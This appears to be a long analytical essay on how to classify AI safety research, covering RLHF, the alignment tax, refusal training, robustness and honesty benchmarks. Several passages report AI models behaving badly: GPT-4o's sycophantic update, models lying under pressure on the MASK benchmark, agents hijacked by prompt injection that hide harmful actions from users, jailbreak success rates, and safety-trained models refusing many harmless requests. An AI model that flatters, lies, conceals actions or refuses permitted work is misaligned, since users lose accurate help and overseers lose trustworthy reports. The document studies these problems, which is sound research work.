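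After ChatGPT's release, some people in the safety community argued that RLHF research had been a mistake. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his own work on it at OpenAI. He had never expected basic RLHF to be enough, because people can't judge the consequences of everything a powerful system does, and such a system might behave well until it is too late to correct it. He wanted to develop methods that might fix this, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. These methods also learn from expensive human judgements, which most researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical, so someone had to build basic RLHF first. He also thought it was hard to interest people in the flaws of a method that nobody had tried.

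The most serious charge against RLHF is that it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that training on good examples worked nearly as well, and made a "wild guess" that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic in the comments found this hard to believe, arguing that ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF was roughly all that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3. Christiano thought ChatGPT had this effect because its chat interface was free and the public had not noticed how good the models already were.

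The two ended up closer than they began, though all their figures are guesswork. The critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was a rise of 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Those estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, not for RLHF alone. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF sped up powerful AI by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, so his estimate for RLHF would be much smaller than his estimate for ChatGPT.

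The commenters' one relevant comparison was between two related OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Some regular users thought most of the improvement had come with the earlier model. Another commenter suspected that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, RLHF could have made a large difference to sales even if it improved quality only modestly.

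Critics also say that RLHF hides problems. It teaches a model to avoid what looks bad to people, so behaviour that looks fine but isn't may survive, and developers may relax. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use weak supervisors and check the results with stronger ones. He also expected that developers without RLHF would use cruder patches, not deeper solutions. This is a good answer for researchers, but it is less reassuring about companies, which may release a model because it looks good to users.

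Christiano largely agrees with the objection that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He thinks the benefit was having it sooner, so that work on the next methods could begin. But he concedes that most of those methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, and that he had underestimated the model size needed for debate by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something better suited to small models. The same objection also weakens the charge that RLHF sped up AI, since work that others would soon have done can't have accelerated progress by much.

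The defence is reasonable for the years it covers, but it is a poor argument for counting RLHF work today, when nobody needs convincing that the basic method is practical. Christiano himself says that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research. He wants each project to explain which important failure it addresses, and favours work on

- failures that are too rare or too costly to train on directly;
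- correct answers in areas where human supervisors can't easily judge them;
- models that seem to know something and don't say it, or know what people want and do something else;
- small, deliberate demonstrations of the failures that could be catastrophic in stronger systems.

### The alignment tax, and whether it can be negative

The alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry, includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formula for the loss in reasoning. If *J*₀ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and *J*₁ the score afterwards,

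tax = max(0, *J*₀ − *J*₁)

The tax is 4 if a model's score drops from 70 to 66, and zero if it rises to 72, because the formula counts only losses.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that companies will adopt a safety technique out of self-interest if it also makes models more capable. RLHF is its main example, since GPT-4 was both more useful and better aligned than the raw model it came from.

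However, whether the tax is positive or negative depends on which model is the baseline. A commenter under that post pointed out that raters could reward helpfulness alone, and that this would probably not make the model less capable. The realistic alternative to a safe chatbot is therefore one trained only to be helpful, because hardly anyone would pay for the raw model. Suppose that a raw model scores 40 for usefulness, a version trained only for helpfulness scores 80, and a version trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness scores 76. The tax is −36 compared with the raw model and +4 compared with the helpful-only one, and only the second figure measures the usefulness lost to safety training.

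A negative alignment tax means developers will use the technique, which counts in the work's favor under the expected-effect rule and against it under the neglectedness rule. With a positive tax, companies might not do the work unprompted, but they also might not use the result. Research that lowers a positive tax can reasonably count as safety research even though it improves the product. The EA Forum entry *Alignment tax* lists lowering the tax as one of Christiano's two approaches to the problem; the other is getting developers to accept it.

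Another commenter noted that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while the easiest dangerous system remained easier to build than the easiest safe one. A negative alignment tax for RLHF therefore doesn't show that safe AI is easier to build overall.

### Five parts of post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. It has at least five parts that an overview can label separately:

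| Part | What the developer rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and instruction-following | Doing what the user asked | A summary stays under 100 words, as requested. |
| Refusal training | Declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones | The model won't help to make a poison, but explains how to kill a frozen computer program. |
| Honesty and anti-sycophancy training | Saying what is true when the user would like to hear something else | The model points out that a business plan loses money. |
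| Character and written principles | Fitting a description of how the model should behave | The model stays polite when a user insults it. |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Answers that a program can confirm | The model's code passes a set of tests. |

Developers often mix these parts in one training run. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written principles and whether users like the answers among the factors the company considers when setting rewards. The parts still have different effects, so a single label would be misleading.

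### Helpfulness and instruction-following

The benchmarks for preference fine-tuning and instruction-following mostly behave like capability benchmarks. MT-Bench clearly does, and Chatbot Arena probably does. Training on preferences can still reduce capability. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) varied how strongly a preference reward influenced two models. With a stronger influence, Qwen2.5-7B's score on school arithmetic fell from 82.2 to 65.5, while Llama 3.1 8B lost only about 2 points. The paper describes the overall loss in reasoning as slight, which seems too weak a word for Qwen's 17-point drop. But the reward covered honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so it isn't clear which of them caused the loss.

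The effect of instruction-following on safety depends on who gives the instructions, as InstructGPT's toxic answers showed. Obedience to limits matters for safety because an agent that deletes files after its user told it not to is dangerous, however capable it is. Work on which instruction a model should follow when a developer's rules conflict with a user's request matters for safety too. An overview could count these topics as safety research without counting every improvement in how well a model keeps to a word limit.

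### Refusal training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how refusal training affects a model that has learned to reason at length. They tried two sets of 1,000 training examples on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. One set had short refusals with a fixed snippet of reasoning, and the other had long reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
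|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after long-reasoning examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The long examples weakened reasoning less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. In another reasoning model, they lowered accuracy on a science test by 8 points without reducing harmful answers. The measure of harm is also rather broad. Huang and colleagues print one question classed as harmful that asks for a Spanish swear word.

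Sun and colleagues show that much of this tax is avoidable. At each training step, their method works out one direction of change that would improve safety, *g*_s, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*_r. If the two conflict, so that *g*_s · *g*_r is negative, it replaces the safety direction with

*g*_s − (*g*_s · *g*_r / ‖*g*_r‖²) *g*_r

In a model with only two adjustable numbers, if reasoning improves in the direction (1, 0) and safety in the direction (−1, 2), the corrected safety direction is (0, 2). The correction removes the −1, which would have harmed reasoning, and keeps the rest. Sun and colleagues also train on mathematics and programming at the same time to keep those skills.

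For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. By the formula above, that is a tax of only 0.7 points. But the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests that look harmful reduced this to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. Reporting only the reasoning tax would have left out the main drawback for users.

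Refusal training can therefore produce differential safety progress, but someone classifying the work needs to know how the training changed the same starting model's harmful answers, general capability and false refusals. False refusals need not get worse, judging by OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5, which produced more helpful answers.

### Honesty and anti-sycophancy training

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them to win approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can exploit quirks in the people who judge it without giving better answers. This happened in April 2025 to a product with about 500 million weekly users.

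OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 25. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company initially concluded that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

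For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while predicted user ratings score them at 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55. User ratings may be useful most of the time and still reverse the result in cases like this.

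OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Standard behaviour evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of the positive user data. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made that research part of its pre-release checks.

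This is the clearest case for separating honesty from helpfulness. Both involve preference fine-tuning, but here more optimisation for what users liked made the model worse. It also supports critics who said that training on approval can hide problems, at least from a company that judges its models mainly by approval. But OpenAI acted within days once the problem was obvious, so companies have some reason to work on sycophancy, though less reason to look for milder flattery that users enjoy.

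OpenAI did not report how removing sycophancy affects general capability. *Flexible Realignment* gives limited evidence about honesty more broadly. Qwen's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.4 to 61.1 while its arithmetic score fell, so greater capability is unlikely to explain the gain.

### Character and written principles

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They found that modest interventions such as prompting helped larger models more and did not compromise their performance. Developers have since written much longer descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

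The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. A written principle evidently does little if other rewards outweigh it and no test checks for it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. It later decided that personality problems could block a release.

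Neither statement measures what training on written principles does by itself, so the evidence for this part is the weakest of the five. The content of a principle is a better guide to classification than the training method, because a company can use the same method to train a model to "admit when you are unsure," which is about safety, and to "be warm and playful," which is mostly about the product.

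### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. It doesn't need human preferences and is usually used to improve capabilities. DeepSeek used it to teach its R1 model to reason, then added a training stage for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The evidence on safety is worrying but indirect. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the model that became much more harmful had learned by imitating written reasoning, not by reinforcement learning. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that deeper reasoning raised accuracy but weakened alignment, but it varied how much models reasoned when answering, not how developers trained them. Sun and colleagues tested R1 itself and found that it gave safe answers 94.6% of the time on one benchmark, while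 its reasoning passed the benchmark's safety check only 38.0% of the time. Without a version of R1 from before the reasoning stage, we can't tell how much of this gap came from that stage.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the more optimistic claim that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. It cites as evidence OpenAI's o1, which did four times better on a hard jailbreak test. A commenter replied that OpenAI's public documentation neither confirms nor denies that it trained o1 by rewarding each step.

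The choice of algorithm doesn't determine the classification either. Sun and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for mathematics and safety, with different rewards. They call the safety rewards verifiable, but these were grades from another language model, which are far easier to dispute than the answer to an equation. The mathematics part is capability training, even when its purpose is to protect reasoning during safety training. The paper as a whole belongs under refusal training.

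### Which parts to count

The table applies the five inclusion rules to typical current work in each part. "If shown" means the paper must compare versions of the same model and report both capability and safety.

| Part | Topic | Intention | Expected effect | Differential progress | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and instruction-following | Yes | Usually no | Disputed | Rarely | No |
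| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Probably good | If shown | Partly |
| Honesty and anti-sycophancy training | Yes | Yes | Probably good | If shown | Partly |
| Character and written principles | Usually | Depends on the principle | Depends on the principle | If shown | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | No | No | Disputed | No | No |

For a general overview, a sensible default is to count refusal training and honesty training as safety research, and to leave out reinforcement learning on checkable tasks unless it rewards a safety property. Character work should count when the principle involved concerns harm or honesty. Helpfulness and instruction-following should have a separate entry, marked as mainly commercial, because readers will expect to find RLHF somewhere. That entry should stay out of the totals so that whole product teams aren't counted as safety researchers.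 Any work there on obeying limits, or on the failures in Christiano's list, can move into the safety total.

A funder should be stricter and start from the last two columns. Refusal training that any chatbot company would do before a launch doesn't need a grant, but a test for the kind of flattery users enjoy might need one.

Many papers will fall into more than one category, and the compiler should then classify them by what the researchers measured. A paper that reports only an overall preference score belongs under helpfulness, even if its introduction is about human values. InstructGPT's main result belongs there too, while its tests of toxicity and invented facts are safety evidence. An overview of work from 2022 could still count the whole project as safety research, because it was meant to test an alignment method that few others were using. A team repeating the work today would need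 a stronger reason, since the method is now common.

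## Classifying robustness research

Refusal training helps only if the refusals hold when someone tries to get round them. Research on that problem goes by the name of robustness, but so does a good deal of work with quite different links to capability. An overview should separate three kinds:

- Natural shift: the data change for ordinary reasons. A tumour detector that learned from some hospitals' slides has to read slides from a new hospital, which stains them differently.
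- Altered inputs: someone changes an input slightly to cause an error. A few adjusted pixels, which a person wouldn't notice, make a classifier misread a photograph.
- Safeguard robustness: someone tries to get past limits that the developer has set. A user may want help with a weapon (misuse), or an attacker may hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads (injection).

ETO would ordinarily count all three, because its definition groups malicious inputs, distribution shift and noisy data together. But a model can handle one kind well and another very badly. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on tasks with everyday faults, such as missing or incorrect information. On a set of professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 4.4% of its score, the second-smallest loss of the ten. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports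 that low-skill attackers got past the same model's safeguards 98–100% of the time. One attack that had worked on the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

### Natural changes in data

Robustness to natural shift is the kind most closely tied to general progress. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, mostly image classifiers. It measured each model's accuracy on new examples from the same source as its training data (standard accuracy) and on examples from elsewhere (shifted accuracy). When the two scores were plotted against each other, the models usually fell almost exactly on a straight line, once the axes were rescaled to account for the 100% limit on accuracy. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, standard accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version. For satellite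 images from later years, it explained 98.4%.

Classifiers were generally less accurate on shifted data than on standard data, but the two accuracies rose together. Larger models, longer training and more data of the same kind improved both without changing the relationship between them. A team could therefore improve its score on shifted data just by building a classifier that was more accurate on standard data.

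A year earlier, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had proposed a measure that allows for this. They fit the line to ordinary models, use it to predict a model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy, and count only the gain above the prediction:

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

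Suppose a model scores 80% on the standard test and 66% on the shifted test, where the line predicts 60%. Its effective robustness is 6 points.

A method can give a model effective robustness and still make it worse. Suppose this model scored 86% on the standard test and 69% on the shifted test before researchers applied their method. The method then produced 6 points of effective robustness but lowered both scores, with shifted accuracy falling to 66%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. Here it is 66 − 69 = −3 points, and users would be better off with the old model.

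The results were similar in their tests on neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but which a classifier may label differently. On one of these tests, models trained to resist altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but among models with the same standard design, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points.

Across 204 ImageNet models, most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, meaning no accuracy beyond what a model's score on the original test set would predict. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though this didn't always work. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, one of the best models trained this way scored 2.1 points above the prediction, while another, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below it. Developers also gather more varied data to make models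 more capable, so this exception is weak evidence that natural robustness needs its own safety researchers.

Effective robustness measures differential safety progress, using standard accuracy instead of general capability. It is easier to apply than the safety-capabilities ratio Hendrycks and Mazeika had in mind, because robustness and standard accuracy are measured on the same task and in the same units.

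Standard accuracy doesn't always predict accuracy under natural shift, though. When Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than chance on this task, to 95% at a new one. A hospital that chose between these models by their standard accuracy would learn almost nothing about how they would perform on its own patients. Training on artificially varied images reduced the spread considerably but didn't remove it. In a case like this, work on natural shift addresses errors that ordinary accuracy work doesn't, and those errors could kill people.

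Nobody has yet shown a linear relationship between general capability and robustness in AI agents. Xu and colleagues tested ten models by changing one source of information at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the description of a tool. They removed details, added irrelevant ones or introduced an error, and checked that the task could still be solved. The models lost an average of 21.8% of their score on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and could have been due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is one point below DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a general capability index, lost 46.6% of its score on the professional tasks.

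Each model attempted only 25 original tasks per benchmark, so single comparisons like this one are unreliable. The failures are more informative. Xu and colleagues read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but not the changed one, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. Acting on an outdated refund policy without checking it becomes a more serious failure as people let agents spend money, and a higher score on the original tasks wouldn't reveal it.

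### Inputs altered to cause errors

Making a classifier resist altered inputs can lower its ordinary accuracy, which is a good reason to treat this work differently. In adversarial training, the usual defence, the developer looks at each step for the small change to an input that would confuse the model most, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that this improved accuracy on ordinary images when training data were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when models were trained on the full training sets.

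They also constructed a simple task in which the conflict is unavoidable. A classifier has to guess a label from one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many very weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, and each leans towards the right answer by 0.03 on average, with random noise of standard deviation 1. One weak clue is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

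An attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.06 turns the average lean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The same small shift hardly affects the strong clue. More generally, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most *δ*, then

accuracy under attack ≤ *δ* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.95 the limit is 19*δ*. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that relies on the strong clue alone gets 95% with or without an attack. More data wouldn't remove the conflict, because it comes from the task itself.

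The proof covers only this artificial task, and real photographs may contain enough strong clues for a model to be both accurate and robust. But many experiments have found the trade-off in practice. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for natural shift: methods that stop a model from relying on shortcuts often reduce its accuracy on familiar data. This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too. Even if that pattern holds across classifiers, removing a shortcut from one of them can make it worse on the data where the shortcut worked.

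Ren and colleagues found that two tests of vision models, both of which they classed as adversarial robustness, had opposite relationships with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that an older classifier got wrong, and scores on it had a 97.9% correlation with ImageNet accuracy. The other test used gradient-based attacks, which use a model's own internal calculations to find pixel changes that cause errors. Scores on that test had a −41.8% correlation with ImageNet accuracy, so more accurate models tended to be less robust to these attacks.

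Both figures come from 63 adversarially trained models. If those models are independent, Fisher's approximation gives a range of about −60% to −19% around the second figure, so the true correlation is unlikely to be zero or positive.

ImageNet-A belongs with natural shift, despite its reputation as an adversarial test. It is also easy to use for safetywashing, because a modest gain in accuracy can look like a breakthrough in robustness. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the one used to select the photographs scored close to chance on it, and that scores rose steeply for models above that level. Older language tests have a similar weakness. AdvGLUE scores, for example, track capability about as closely as scores on the ordinary questions it distorts.

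Few criminals attack photo classifiers, so research on adversarial robustness can seem remote from actual harm. The better argument for it concerns models that judge other models. In RLHF, for instance, training pushes a system towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, including those it scores highly only by mistake. Ren and colleagues list this among the arguments for robustness work. The argument is reasonable, and it favours work on reward models and monitors over another small improvement in classifying altered photographs.

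### Safeguards under misuse and injection

When Ren and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks in 2024, more capable chat models did slightly worse. Most later results suggest that more capable models are more robust, but the link is still weak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used data from a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. Capability, measured by scores on the science exam GPQA, explained only 9.7% of the differences in robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes the contest, notes that GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

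*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models with injected instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user no hint of it in its final reply. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their correlation with GPQA scores was −0.31. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the equivalent correlation was −0.28 across 19 models, with attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%.

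These correlations are small, but they come from small samples. By Fisher's approximation, the true figure could be anywhere from −0.74 to 0.29 for the 13 models and from −0.65 to 0.20 for the 19, so more capable models could still be moderately more robust. Even then, capability may not be the cause, because the companies with the most capable models also tend to have the most money to spend on defences.

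Better evidence supports the importance of developers' effort. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, and looked for a way past each one's safeguards that would work for a wide range of requests about biological weapons. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes for the first system, using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new method for the second. The institute attributes progress like this to extra layers of defence, such as safety training, live monitoring of conversations, and faster repair of known weaknesses. It has still found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

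Two systems can differ in many ways besides effort, so comparisons within one model are more convincing. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Davies described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. The model's capability was the same in both cases, and Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in a narrow set of dangers. That investment probably explains most of the difference, although the institute also notes that some dangerous subjects are easier to block because they have fewer legitimate uses.

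Differences between companies have persisted in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also by FAR.AI, reports a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300 of attacker spending. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, which helped to run both contests, estimated that a single attempt at chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once, and if attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 50% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% against Gemini 4 Neon.

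Defences against injection can also work without making a model more capable. In a set of cases where attacks usually succeeded, Nguyen and colleagues reduced the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% by adding protective instructions to the agent's prompt. The loss of performance on ordinary work varied between models. Filters built for chat lowered the rate only to about 44%.

Capability without defences may make prompt injection worse, since an agent that is good at following instructions may also follow an attacker's. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three undefended Llama models and found that the most capable was the most vulnerable on every benchmark. Three models are too few to establish a trend. Training against injection lowered the attack success rate for all three. But a defence that does well on a fixed benchmark can still fail against people who adapt to it. A 70-billion-parameter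 SecAlign model later took part in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, where it belonged to a group of openly available models that were generally less robust than Claude and GPT.

### Which robustness work to count

The case for counting all robustness research as safety research is that failures in use cause harm, whatever their cause. A missed cancer harms the patient whether the model failed because of a different tissue stain or an attack. The boundary between the two kinds of robustness also isn't perfectly sharp, since an agent that never questions what it reads can be misled by an outdated policy document or by one that an attacker wrote.

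On the other side, every product needs to be reliable. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats robustness and accuracy as requirements for any AI model, whatever its purpose, unlike properties such as fairness. If all work on robustness and accuracy is safety research, then so is much of ordinary machine learning. In an example from Ren and colleagues, poor robustness was keeping self-driving cars off the roads, so better robustness would make them more capable as well as safer.

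The second argument is strong for natural shift and weak for safeguards against misuse. A company whose product fails on new data hears about it from its customers. When a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, the customer gets what they asked for and other people suffer. Injection is in between, since the victim is often the customer but may not notice. The two types of safeguard also need separate entries because success at one is little evidence of success at the other. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks that included both types and found essentially unrelated rankings.

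| Kind of work | Default for a general overview | What a paper should report |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | List separately, outside the totals. Count it if it beats the line and failures could seriously hurt people. | Effective and relative robustness, both above zero |
| Altered inputs | Count it, unless the test is a fixed set of hard examples. | Attacks aimed at the defended model, and ordinary accuracy before and after |
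| Safeguards against misuse | Count it. | Attack success on the same model with and without the safeguard, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Safeguards against injection | Count it, marked as partly commercial. | Attack success with and without the defence, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes |

The serious-harm condition excludes work like the bank's typo-robust email classifier, which would beat the line without making anyone safer. Effective robustness doesn't measure how serious the harm could be, so compilers have to judge that themselves, and two may reasonably disagree about, say, a satellite-image classifier. Where there is no line, as with the tissue samples, a paper can instead show that its method improves the worst results at new hospitals without lowering accuracy at familiar ones.

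A funder should be more selective within the last two rows. The leading companies already pay for defences on their own products, at least for the dangers they take most seriously. Protecting openly available models is a more neglected problem. Anyone who downloads one can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitor around it. The UK AI Security Institute has seen much less progress there, even in academic work. It reports early evidence that filtering the training data can help, but how well this works is still unclear.

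## Classifying factuality, honesty and calibration research

A model whose safeguards hold against every attack can still tell its user something false. Overviews tend to put research on this under a single heading, such as "truthfulness" or "factuality", but it concerns three properties:

- Accuracy: the statement is true.
- Honesty: the statement matches what the model represents as true.
- Calibration: the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

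Suppose someone asks four chatbots whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. As far as anyone has found, it doesn't.

| Answer | What the model represents as true | How often it is right when this confident | Accurate | Honest | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I'm 90% sure." | No | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, I'm 60% sure." | Yes | 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, I'm 99% sure." | Yes | 70% | No | Yes | No |
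| "Yes, I'm 99% sure." | No | 70% | No | No | No |

The last two answers are identical, and a fact-checker would mark both wrong. The third chatbot is wrong because it lacks a fact. The fourth has that fact but states the opposite, perhaps because a company that sells hand braces wrote its instructions, so teaching it more medicine wouldn't help.

### TruthfulQA and its reversal

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave true answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest commented on glass and reflections.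 In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

Lin and colleagues thought the larger models were better at imitating people, who often write about mirrors and bad luck. To check whether the wording of the questions was the cause, they changed one to three words in each to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions.

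Scoring may have contributed to larger models' worse results on TruthfulQA. "No comment" counts as a true answer because it asserts nothing false, so a small model that says little can do well. When Lin and colleagues required answers to be informative as well as true, the best model scored 21% and the human participant 87%. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't decline to answer. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), about the Gopher model, noted that the pattern appeared in several model families.

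By 2024 the relation had reversed, and TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on ordinary capability benchmarks do. Preference fine-tuning probably helped, since InstructGPT had already made up facts about half as often as GPT-3. It can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues also found the positive relation in base models, though scores rose somewhat faster with capability among chat models. A plausible reason is that a strong enough model learns both the mirror story and that it is a superstition. Newer models may also have trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021.

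Lin and colleagues predicted that models five times larger were unlikely to do dramatically better, and they expected fine-tuning to help more. That forecast was cautious, but their broader conclusion that scale was unlikely to solve such failures now looks wrong.

In 2021 TruthfulQA met Hendrycks and colleagues' condition that greater capability might make the problem worse. By 2024 it no longer met it, although its questions had not changed. An overview should therefore record when it classified a benchmark and which models' results it used. TruthfulQA was still in use in 2026, when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included it among their eight safety benchmarks.

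### Measuring honesty apart from knowledge

TruthfulQA can't tell the third chatbot from the fourth, because it compares answers only with the facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that also compares them with what the model says when it has no reason to lie. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and goes through three steps:

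1. The researchers put the model under pressure to state something false, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood.
2. They ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if the fact is a matter of yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims.

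The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie.

"Belief" here means only an answer the model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure, so the definition doesn't depend on whether language models believe things as people do. The team labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated procedure's 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, out of role, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the procedure 83.6% of the time.

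Lying was common among the leading models of early 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lying on 26.6% of examples and Grok 2 on 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. Fisher's approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −80% to −28% for the honesty correlation if the models are independent, so a positive relation looks unlikely.

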